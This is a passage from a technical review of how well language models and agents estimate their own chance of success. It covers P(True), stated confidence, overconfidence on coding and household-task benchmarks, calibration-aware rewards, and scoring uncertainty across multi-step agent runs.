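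Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer a question, then showed it the question with its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the reply "True". This avoids the wording problem of ordinary token probabilities, because a model that can phrase an answer in several ways can still give "True" a probability near 1 when shown any one of them. But P(True) requires access to token probabilities. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, compared confidence methods on four models and could compute P(True) only on the two platforms that expose those probabilities.

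Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and code. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, and most measures improved with model size. Including worked examples in the prompt made P(True) well calibrated but improved its AUROC less. The models tended to find their own answers plausible, which made judging them harder, but they judged better after seeing several of their other answers.

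This paper is the main source for the idea that language models know what they know, but its evidence comes almost entirely from models without post-training. It covers models trained with human feedback only briefly. Those models seemed miscalibrated, but a simple temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several tests.

In the same paper, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right, which the paper calls P(IK), for "I know". The predictions were good on the kind of question used in training but poorly calibrated on other kinds. A model could predict well by learning which questions are hard for everyone, so the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which suggests that the models have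 some self-knowledge in addition to a sense of which questions are hard.

A stated confidence is simpler to get, because the user just asks the model for a number from 0 to 100. This works through any API and after any kind of output, including a long agent run, and adds a few tokens. Alternatively, the model answers in ordinary prose, and a second model converts hedging phrases such as "might" or "almost certainly" into a number.

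*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared confidence estimates from token probabilities, stated numbers and hedging words across 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Hedging words gave the best estimates on average, improving both ECE and AUROC by roughly 10% over the next-best method. A model's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of its confidence estimates. GPT-4.1 was accurate but poorly calibrated, while a less accurate Qwen3 model gave some of the best estimates under all three methods.

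The lead of hedging words should be treated with some caution. The prompt asked for both a number and hedged wording, so the study doesn't show how well spontaneous hedges work. Some of the smallest models didn't follow the instructions, and the model that rated their answers for uncertainty tended to give these replies high scores. Many of these replies were wrong, so the AUROC rose for a reason that has little to do with self-knowledge. Tao and colleagues checked the rating model only on a small scale.

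### Hard and easy questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models for numeric confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap varied with difficulty, as in what psychologists call the hard-easy effect, where people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

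To measure the effect cleanly, the study introduced a test called LifeEval. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the difficulty can vary while the question stays the same. The models' confidence rose as the margin widened, but by less than the true probability did. At 1 year they stated 34.2% on average, while the true figure was 9.6%, and at 20 years they stated 80.5%, while the true figure was 92.0%.

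The study fitted a line relating each model's overconfidence to the difficulty of the question. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means it hardly responds to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, had a slope of 0.996. Its stated confidence averaged about 80%, but it scored 53%. The average slope was 0.17 for the five models sold as reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models, and the average ECE was 0.04 and 0.15 respectively. The reasoning models also gave less coarse estimates, of which 61% were multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for the chat models. Coarse estimates produce ties, which limit how well confidence scores can rank answers.

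How overconfident a model looks depends partly on how hard the test is, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. A model whose confidence stays near 80% looks overconfident on a benchmark where it succeeds 25% of the time and underconfident on one where it succeeds 95% of the time.

### Coding agents on SWE-bench Pro

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can predict their success at multi-step tasks. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a patch counted as a success if it passed the tests. A second agent, built on the same model, then estimated the probability of success. It could read and search the code and inspect the code's history,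 but not run or change anything.

Before the attempt, the estimating agent saw only the task and the code. During the attempt, it saw the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch and was asked either to judge whether the patch was correct or to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows the results before and after the attempt, with the paper's 95% intervals in brackets.

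| Model (actual success) | Estimate | Mean predicted success | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 [0.50, 0.75] |
| | after | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 [0.46, 0.70] |
| | after, bug-finding | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 [0.42, 0.68] |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | after | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | after, bug-finding | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 [0.43, 0.70] |
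| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 [0.49, 0.78] |
| | after | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 [0.42, 0.67] |
| | after, bug-finding | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 [0.51, 0.76] |

Every average estimate is far above the actual success rate. Across models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%. Always estimating 35%, GPT's overall success rate, would give a Brier score of 0.23. GPT's estimates after the work had a worse score of 0.40. Under all three prompts, the other two models also scored worse than if they had always given their overall success rates.

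The hard-easy effect probably explains part of the gap, since the agents failed most of these tasks, but it doesn't explain why the estimates ranked attempts poorly. Only one of the reported AUROC intervals, for Claude with the bug-finding prompt, is entirely above 0.5. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the data are consistent with a modest ability to rank attempts, but rule out a strong one for most of these estimates. Estimates made during the work fell as the work went on, but by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones.

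For all three models, estimates made before the attempt ranked tasks slightly better than the ordinary estimates made afterwards, even though the later ones used more information. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. For example, one task was to expose a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the attempt, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success because the exact name of an internal setting was hard to know. After reading a tidy patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

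### Looking for bugs, or just subtracting

The bug-finding prompt gave every model its lowest ECE. On a task about a missing search field, the ordinary reviewer gave a failing patch an 85% chance of success because its one added line looked sensible. The bug-finding reviewer traced the output code, found that it would still drop the field, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The bug-finding prompt roughly doubled the cost per task, from $0.23 to $0.52.

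For GPT, the average improvement came from lower confidence across the board, not better judgment. The bug-finding prompt lowered confidence by 0.11 on patches that worked and by 0.12 on patches that failed, so the estimates separated the two no better than before. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. However, the scaled estimates still have an AUROC of only 0.58. They mostly reflect GPT's success rate of about a third on such tasks, which is useful for planning but of little help in finding the bad patches.

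The drop was larger on failed patches than on successful ones for both Gemini (0.18 against 0.05) and Claude (0.16 against 0.08). This suggests that their judgment did improve somewhat, although neither difference is significant with so few tasks.

Asking a different model does not easily solve the problem of overconfidence. Before the work began, the three models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. In a smaller check, reviewers were also overconfident about other models' patches, so a preference for their own work cannot be the main cause.

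### Later tests

Zhang and colleagues provide the closest comparison with newer models. Four models wrote patches for about 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set, and stated their confidence at the end of the same output.

| Model | Success rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40% | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% | 0.18 | 0.83 |
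| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 0.11 | 0.79 |

These scores rank attempts far better than those on SWE-bench Pro. Newer models may have improved, but the setup also differed. The tasks were easier, each model produced its patch in a single call, and no separate agent made the estimate. The setup must account for some of the difference, because even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is older than Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.70.

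Results outside coding look more like those of Kaddour and colleagues. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, ran GPT-5.1 on five sets of shopping, household and website tasks. The model's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all five, with ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. Asking for more detailed uncertainty reports also seemed to distract the agents slightly. Averaged over five models, task success fell from 28.6% with a plain confidence report to 27.0% with the most detailed report. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

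### Why the numbers are too high

Post-training is often suspected of making models overconfident. Human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and a model trained on their ratings can learn to sound sure. Reasoning models also undergo reinforcement learning in which the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores as high as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance scores no higher than a mistake.

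*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) measured the effect of such training on Qwen2.5-7B. After training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, the model was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that wrote 100% after every answer would get the same figures. On six other datasets, the average ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

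But the base model already had an ECE of 0.53 on HotpotQA before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning did not create the problem. Tao and colleagues found the opposite effect in another model family, Qwen3. The post-trained versions had better calibration and discrimination than the base versions under all three methods. Because post-training covers many procedures with different rewards, the evidence supports attributing overconfidence to rewards that ignore confidence, but not to post-training in general.

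Many benchmarks also encourage models to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that developers optimise models to do well on such benchmarks, and that a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* names eight well-known benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. This scoring explains well why models answer when they should abstain, but it explains inflated confidence percentages less directly. A model could guess and still report 30% confidence, and the benchmarks give developers no reason to make that figure accurate.

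Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the mechanism behind overconfidence in two models with 3 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the transcript with the correct one and changed nothing else. They selected the cases in which confidence fell sharply after the swap, meaning that the model had rated its wrong answer well above the correct one. By comparing the two versions, they traced the high ratings to a small group of components in the middle and later layers. Removing under 1% of the connections between components eliminated 74 to 79% of the preference for high numbers in these cases. The components were largely the same across different sets of questions.

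Shifting the activity of ten components lowered ECE on PopQA from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other. A similar test on a 7-billion-parameter model also gave a large reduction. ECE would also fall if the shift merely lowered every stated confidence, so these results don't show that confidence came to track correctness better. Identifying the components shows where in the network the high stated confidence arises, but not why training produced it.

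Tools can raise confidence as well. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence in its wrong answers, with and without tools. On HotpotQA, it was 0.86 without tools, 0.91 when a prompt let the model search for documents, and 0.97 after reinforcement learning with search. Running code lowered confidence. On the mathematics set MATH-500, it fell from 0.97 without tools to 0.91 with code, and to 0.89 after training.

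The proposed explanation is that a search nearly always returns text that seems to support some answer, whereas faulty code can produce an error or an absurd result. The evidence comes from one small model, and the search and code tests used different kinds of questions, so the type of tool may not fully explain the difference. The explanation does fit the SWE-bench Pro study, in which the reviewing agents could read code but not run it.

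### Rewarding honest confidence

If rewards that ignore confidence are part of the problem, one remedy is to include confidence in the reward. Damani and colleagues have the model write an answer and a confidence $q$, and pay it

$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence, the same error that the Brier score averages. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right:

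| | States 0.9 | States 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if right | $1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$ | $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$ |
| Reward if wrong | $0 - 0.9^2 = -0.81$ | $0 - 0.6^2 = -0.36$ |
| Average reward | 0.27 | 0.36 |

A model that bluffs gets a slightly higher reward when its answer is right but a much lower one when it is wrong. Under the ordinary reward, both columns would average 0.6 regardless of the confidence the model states.

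For any probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the model states the true probability that its answer is right, so the model does best to state that probability for any given answer. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

That second property depends on the form of the penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score probabilities, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% confidence would average $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. It could score higher, at 0, by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

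In the HotpotQA experiment, the new reward reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under the ordinary reward. On mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The improvement partly carried over to the six datasets outside the training set, where average ECE was 0.21 instead of 0.46 and AUROC was 0.68 instead of 0.50. The answer's token probability ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better (AUROC 0.72), but its ECE was 0.36 and it did worse on the other datasets.

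Xuan and colleagues object that a right answer stated with 0% confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong answer stated with 0%. A model could settle for safe failure. The formula for the average reward shows when this matters: on a hard question, raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only $0.04 - 0.01 = 0.03$ to the reward, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary one. Their alternative gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, with a bonus or penalty for confidence on top:

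$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1 - (1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if wrong.} \end{cases}$$

Honest confidence maximises this reward only if the weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal. A larger penalty for wrong answers would teach the model to understate its confidence. On search agents with 3 to 7 billion parameters, this kind of training cut ECE by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17% compared with the baselines, while accuracy remained competitive.

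### Knowing the task or knowing the attempt

An agent needs a confidence score before it finishes its work, when there is no answer to check. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step the probability that the whole run would succeed. The agent worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and made six attempts at each task during training. Each attempt's outcome was the label for all its steps, and the reward penalized the squared difference between each stated probability and that label.

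Four versions of the reward reduced ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while task success stayed near 20%. Much of that reduction came from the agent learning that failure is common. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. The agent's confidence also got better at ranking steps, which is stronger evidence of learning. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56 to 66% led to success, compared with 49% before training.

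AUROC can rise because an agent's stated confidence better separates easy tasks from hard ones, or because it better separates successful from failed attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent nearly always puts a mug on a desk successfully and nearly always fails to heat an egg. If it states 0.9 on every mug run and 0.1 on every egg run, its AUROC will be high, even though its confidence does not distinguish good attempts from bad ones at either task. Hathidara therefore computed AUROC separately between tasks, using the average confidence for each task, and within tasks, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task.

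Over the first three steps, the between-task AUROC rose from 0.83 before training to between 0.85 and 0.90 after it, though only one of the four increases was statistically significant. The within-task AUROC did not improve significantly, going from 0.61 to between 0.59 and 0.66. Few tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so the analysis could have missed a small within-task gain. The clearest change was at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback, where the overall AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70 while the within-task AUROC stayed at chance.

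The training method favours this result. When all six attempts at a task end the same way, the reward pushes the confidence for that task towards the shared outcome at every step and doesn't distinguish one attempt from another. Such a score can help decide which tasks to hand to a person, but an airline couldn't use it to find out which of two attempts to change the same booking went wrong.

Models may still be able to learn to distinguish between attempts at the same task. When Hathidara repeated the training in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over whole runs.

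## From single answers to whole agent runs

A simple way to score an agent run is to multiply the confidence scores of its steps. If each step independently succeeds with probability 0.99, a run succeeds 90% of the time with 10 steps, 61% with 50 steps ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$) and 37% with 100 steps, so an agent that gets almost every step right can still fail most long tasks.

The calculation assumes that a run fails if any step fails, so the run's correctness label is the product of its steps' labels, $Y = \prod_t Y_t$. It also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. Real agents often violate both assumptions. Lin and colleagues prove that violating independence alone can make the product wrong for the run, even when the confidence in every step is perfectly calibrated.

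### Correlated steps

For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, the probability that both succeed is

$$P_{\text{both}} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2,$$

where $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of the outcome of step $i$.

Suppose both steps depend on the same fair coin, succeeding on heads and failing on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each. The run also succeeds half the time, but multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25. If instead step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, both confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds. The step confidences are identical in the two cases, although the correlation between the steps is 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

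An agent's mistakes tend to be positively correlated because each step builds on earlier ones. If the agent misreads the travel date, it searches the wrong day, picks the wrong flight and quotes the wrong price. Mistakes can also be negatively correlated, for example when a thorough search uses up steps the agent needs to complete the booking.

Over a long run, the same step confidences are compatible with very different success rates. If a run has 50 steps at 0.99, each step fails in 1% of runs. The success rate is 99% if all the failures fall in the same 1% of runs, but 50% if no two failures fall in the same run, because half of all runs then contain one. So even if each step is guaranteed to go wrong at most 1% of the time, up to half of all 50-step runs can go wrong.

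If one failure sinks the run, there is an exact formula, but it multiplies conditional probabilities:

$$\Pr(Y = 1) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(Y_t = 1 \mid Y_1 = \dots = Y_{t-1} = 1).$$

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. An agent's confidence in a step usually isn't this probability, because the agent may be working from an earlier mistake it hasn't noticed. The factors are also hard to estimate from labelled runs, because fewer runs remain error-free at later steps.

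Lin and colleagues measured the correlation in ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores. The simulation's built-in planner computes how many steps remain to the goal, and a step counts as correct if it does not increase that number. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives 0.49, but the actual chance of completing them without an error was 0.62. For 50 steps, the product is 0.14 and the actual chance was 0.27. The product is too low in both cases, as expected if successes are positively correlated. The correlation between a step's success and an error-free record up to that point depends on how a correct step is defined. It was 0.04 under this lenient definition and 0.40 under the strictest one.

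Overconfidence instead makes the product too high. If an agent states 0.99 for steps that really succeed 98% of the time, the product over 50 steps is 0.61 when it should be 0.36. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues chained four unrelated questions and counted a chain as correct only if all four answers were right. The ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product. In the one setting where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence in the single answers mattered about ten times as much as the correlation. Because the questions were unrelated, one error was unlikely to cause another, so this experiment shows how overconfidence multiplies but not how strongly real agents' errors depend on each other.

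### When the agent can retry

An agent that can recover from a failed step violates the assumption that any failed step makes the whole run fail. Suppose each of ten steps succeeds with probability 0.9. Without retries, the run succeeds about 35% of the time. If the agent notices every failure and gets one more independent attempt at the step, each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and the run succeeds about 90% of the time.

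One response is to instead label a step correct if the run can still succeed after it. The run's label then equals the product of the step labels by definition. But nobody can determine this label from the step alone, and estimating whether a run can still succeed is the original problem.

Another response is to model recovery directly. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 method that treats a run as moves between a few states until it reaches success or failure. If $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between the unfinished states and $b$ the probabilities of moving from each of them straight to success, the chances of eventual success are

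$$r = (I - Q)^{-1} b.$$

For example, suppose that at each step an agent that is on track has a 0.10 probability of finishing the task and a 0.05 probability of getting into trouble, and otherwise stays on track. An agent in trouble has a 0.5 probability of recovering at each step and a 0.1 probability of failing for good, and otherwise stays in trouble. The formula gives a 92% chance of success from the on-track state and 77% from the trouble state. If recovery were impossible, the chance of success from the on-track state would be 67%. The method assumes that only the current state matters, which is doubtful for an agent with a limited number of steps.

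In ALFWorld, 201 of the Qwen3.5-9B runs contained an error. In 60% of these, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, measured by steps remaining to the goal, but only 10% ended in success. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 63% and 8%. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the steps the agents spent undoing the damage, since each run was limited to 50 steps. Errors may also be more common on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway, so some of these failures may not be due to the error. A warning would have had to come early, because the first error occurred on average 35% of the way through the run for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Both models' stated confidence in the wrong action was about 85%.

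### Tools, users and late labels

In a run, some of the uncertainty comes from outside the model. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, write the total uncertainty of a run as

$$U(\text{run}) = U(\text{request}) + \sum_{i=1}^{T} \bigl[\,U(A_i) + U(O_i)\,\bigr],$$

where $A_i$ is the agent's action at turn $i$, $O_i$ is what comes back from a tool or the user, and each term is conditional on everything before it. Methods for single answers measure only the uncertainty in $A_i$. A seat map may be out of date, or a customer may change their mind, and no amount of sampling from the agent's model would reveal either.

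The agent's model could estimate how predictable the replies are, but its probabilities may be wrong for text it didn't write. Oh and colleagues tested this on customer-service tasks in which a second language model played the customer. The agent's model assigned the customer's messages markedly different probabilities than the model that wrote them did.

Interaction can also reduce uncertainty, for example when the customer says which Friday flight they meant. A method that adds or averages the uncertainty of each step cannot subtract what the agent has learned. In the telecom tasks that Oh and colleagues studied, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. They propose a rule that subtracts the information gained whenever the agent consults a user or tool and its action fits the known facts. The rule needs a classifier for actions and an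 estimate of mutual information, which is hard to compute for text.

The shortage of correctness labels is another obstacle. A single answer gets its label at once, but a run usually gets only one label, at the end, and that label may be wrong. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found that only four label every turn. Researchers can estimate a label for an intermediate step by continuing the run many times from that point and counting the successes. Doing this ten times from every step of a 50-step run takes about 12,000 further steps.

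Comparing actions is harder than comparing answers. Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing, but actions need to be compared by their effect. Lin and colleagues point out that different database queries can return the same result, and that repeating a call can return a different result if the database has changed in between. Agents also often have several good options. If an agent sometimes looks up the booking first and sometimes the baggage rule, its actions vary even though either order works. Oh and colleagues note that high uncertainty at a step can therefore mean either that the agent lacks knowledge or that it has more than one good option.

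Sampling ten answers to a question is practical, but sampling ten 50-step runs takes 500 steps. Repeating a run on a live system may be impossible, because each rerun would change the booking again. Repeated runs need a copy of the environment that the agent can safely alter.

### More than one or two numbers

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that one overall number, or one number each for chance and missing knowledge, is not enough to describe an interactive agent's uncertainty. They propose research on three topics: underspecification, where the user has left out information or hasn't fully defined the task; follow-up questions that reduce the uncertainty; and ways for an agent to express its uncertainty in ordinary language. For example, an airline agent might say that there are two Friday flights and that it hasn't checked whether the fare allows changes. The customer can then say which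 flight they mean and the agent can check the fare rules, whereas a confidence of 0.6 would not show that either step was needed.

Lin and colleagues make a related point about decisions. Two runs can be equally likely to fail while the failures differ greatly in cost, as when an agent opens the wrong file or sends an email to the wrong person. They compare the expected benefit of an intervention $i$, such as asking a human, with that of carrying on:

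$$A_i(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[\text{benefit} \mid i, h_t] - \mathbb{E}[\text{benefit} \mid \text{continue}, h_t],$$

where $h_t$ is the run so far. Suppose both runs have a 30% chance of failure, asking costs 1 point and always prevents it. If the failure would cost 2 points, asking loses $1 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.4$ points on average. If it would cost 100, asking gains 29.

These arguments are convincing about what a single number leaves out, but the number is still needed. The calculation above uses the 30%, and a company can account for the difference in costs by setting a stricter threshold for refunds than for searches. But a threshold doesn't determine whether the agent should ask the customer or consult the database. Kirchhof and colleagues propose a direction for research and don't yet provide a method that others can compare with a confidence score.

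### Existing scores on whole runs

Oh and colleagues tested whether existing scores predict success on *τ²-Bench*, the customer-service suite with the airline tasks. They ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on its retail and telecom tasks and averaged each score over each run. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model and tasks | Success rate | Token probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
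| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The values range from 0.47 to 0.69, where random guessing would give 0.5. The scores correlated significantly with success only for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks. The last row is the least informative because Kimi-K2.5 failed few of these tasks.

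Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and MiniMax-M3, attempted 478 tasks: 200 from BFCL-v4, a tool-use benchmark, and 278 from the airline, retail and telecom parts of *τ²-Bench*. They recorded one run per task at temperature 0 and tested how well each score predicted the run's outcome. They added three runs at temperature 0.7 to measure how consistently the agent behaved.

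They computed three scores from the token probabilities of each action and combined each score across turns by taking the mean, the minimum, the first turn or the last turn. Over 20 pairs of model and dataset, this gives 240 AUROC values, of which 91 were below 0.5. About 120 would be below 0.5 if the scores were uninformative, so as a group they did only a little better than guessing. In 21 cases the whole 95% interval was below 0.5, compared with about six expected by chance, so in some settings successful runs did have lower token probabilities than failed ones.

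The rule for combining turns can determine whether a score works at all. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the mean sequence probability over all turns had an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.228 for the sequence probability of the first turn alone. No rule worked for every model and dataset, so a developer needs labelled runs from the intended use to choose one.

Self-assessment, measured as P(True), did better on the whole. After each run, the model saw the transcript and judged whether the run had succeeded. On BFCL-v4, P(True) had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 for all five models. On the airline tasks, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.66 depending on the model.

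Bouchard and Chauhan compared reruns in several ways. They checked whether the agent's final messages contradicted each other. They also compared the kinds of action in each run. If one run looks up a booking, searches flights and changes the booking, while another looks up the booking, searches flights and calls a human, they share two of four kinds of action and score 0.5. In a third comparison, a separate language model read two transcripts and judged whether they reached the same outcome, but not whether that outcome was right. Among pairs that could be checked against the database, 88% of those the model labelled equivalent were equivalent, and it identified 93% of all equivalent pairs.

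This comparison of outcomes had an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks, one of the best results in the study, but only 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on telecom tasks. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 11% of those tasks, so most comparisons were between two failures. Across *τ²-Bench*, the comparing model judged 95% of pairs of successful runs equivalent, but only 40% of pairs of failed runs. Rerunning works because agents repeat their failures less reliably than their successes, but they still repeat failures often enough that agreement between runs can be misleading.

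### What each kind of score costs

The table shows the resources each method family uses for one task, with three reruns. Bouchard and Chauhan took each family's best AUROC for every pair of model and dataset, then averaged these values.

| Family | Extra runs | Extra model calls | Average of best AUROCs | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Self-assessment | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
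| Reruns, comparing kinds of action | 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Reruns, comparing final messages | 3 | 6, small model | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Reruns, comparing outcomes | 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The averages are biased toward families with many variants, because picking the best of twelve scores after the fact raises the result even if all twelve are noise. Token probabilities had this advantage and still came close to last. Comparing outcomes had only one variant, so its 0.69 is more impressive than the same figure for self-assessment, which had two. But self-assessment takes one extra call, while comparing outcomes takes three reruns, which roughly quadruple the cost of the task. The model that compares the outcomes adds about $0.002.

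On airline tasks, the best score from reruns beat the best self-assessment for all five models, but the difference was statistically clear for only one. So I would start with self-assessment when budgets are tight, and use reruns where a mistake would be serious and a safe copy of the environment exists. More reruns may help, since the average AUROC for comparing outcomes on *τ²-Bench* rose from 0.63 with one rerun to 0.68 with three.

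Keeping the original run and resampling only the agent's next action at each turn takes less compute than full reruns. Bouchard and Chauhan got an AUROC of at most 0.59 this way with GPT-4o-mini on the airline tasks. The best AUROC from full reruns with the same model and tasks was 0.65, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.81, so 50 tasks are too few to show how much worse resampling single actions is.

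### Confidence during a run

The scores above describe finished runs, but an agent that might need help has to report its confidence while it works. Lin and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 HotpotQA questions by searching documents in at most six steps. At each step, the agent stated the probability that its final answer would be right. Among the runs that reached each step, the average stated probability moved steadily from 0.17 below the success rate at step 1 to 0.32 above it at step 6, so the agent began underconfident and ended overconfident.

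Pooling all steps hides this drift. For example, 100 forecasts of 60% might include 75 from early steps, of which 70% come true, and 25 from late steps, of which 30% come true. Overall, 60% come true, so the pooled forecasts look perfectly calibrated even though the late ones are twice as high as they should be. In the experiment, the pooled ECE was 0.125. Recalibrating all steps together by isotonic regression cut it to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

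The drift arises partly because long runs fail more often. The agent was right on 77% of the questions it finished in three steps, but only 13% of the 15 runs that reached the six-step limit succeeded. An agent still searching at step 6 should lower its estimate for that reason alone, and this one didn't lower it enough.

A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was less well calibrated. It answered 72% of the same questions correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen, but its pooled ECE was 0.248, twice Qwen's. It was overconfident at every step, by 0.25 early in the run and by 0.61 late, though the late figure comes from only 13 forecasts.

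ALFWorld allows much longer runs, of up to 50 steps. The table shows Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld results for two small open models. The AUROC values are calculated from the pooled forecasts of all steps in all runs.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 51% | 32% |
| Stated confidence minus success rate, steps 1–10 | −0.12 | +0.30 |
| Stated confidence minus success rate, steps 41–50 | +0.42 | +0.83 |
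| AUROC of stated confidence in the run | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AUROC of the product of step confidences | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| AUROC of the number of steps taken so far | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The number of steps predicted failure better than the agent's stated confidence did. A gap of 0.83 between stated confidence and success rate means that Llama's stated confidence averaged at least 83% in the last ten steps, while fewer than one run in five succeeded.

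The step count gets its high AUROC from comparing early steps with late ones, so it can't show which of two runs at step 20 is more likely to fail. Likewise, Llama's 0.29 may come mostly from its confidence rising over time while the chance of success falls, and its confidence could still carry some information about runs at the same step. Monitors should therefore be compared with the step count as a baseline and also tested on how well their scores rank runs at a fixed step.

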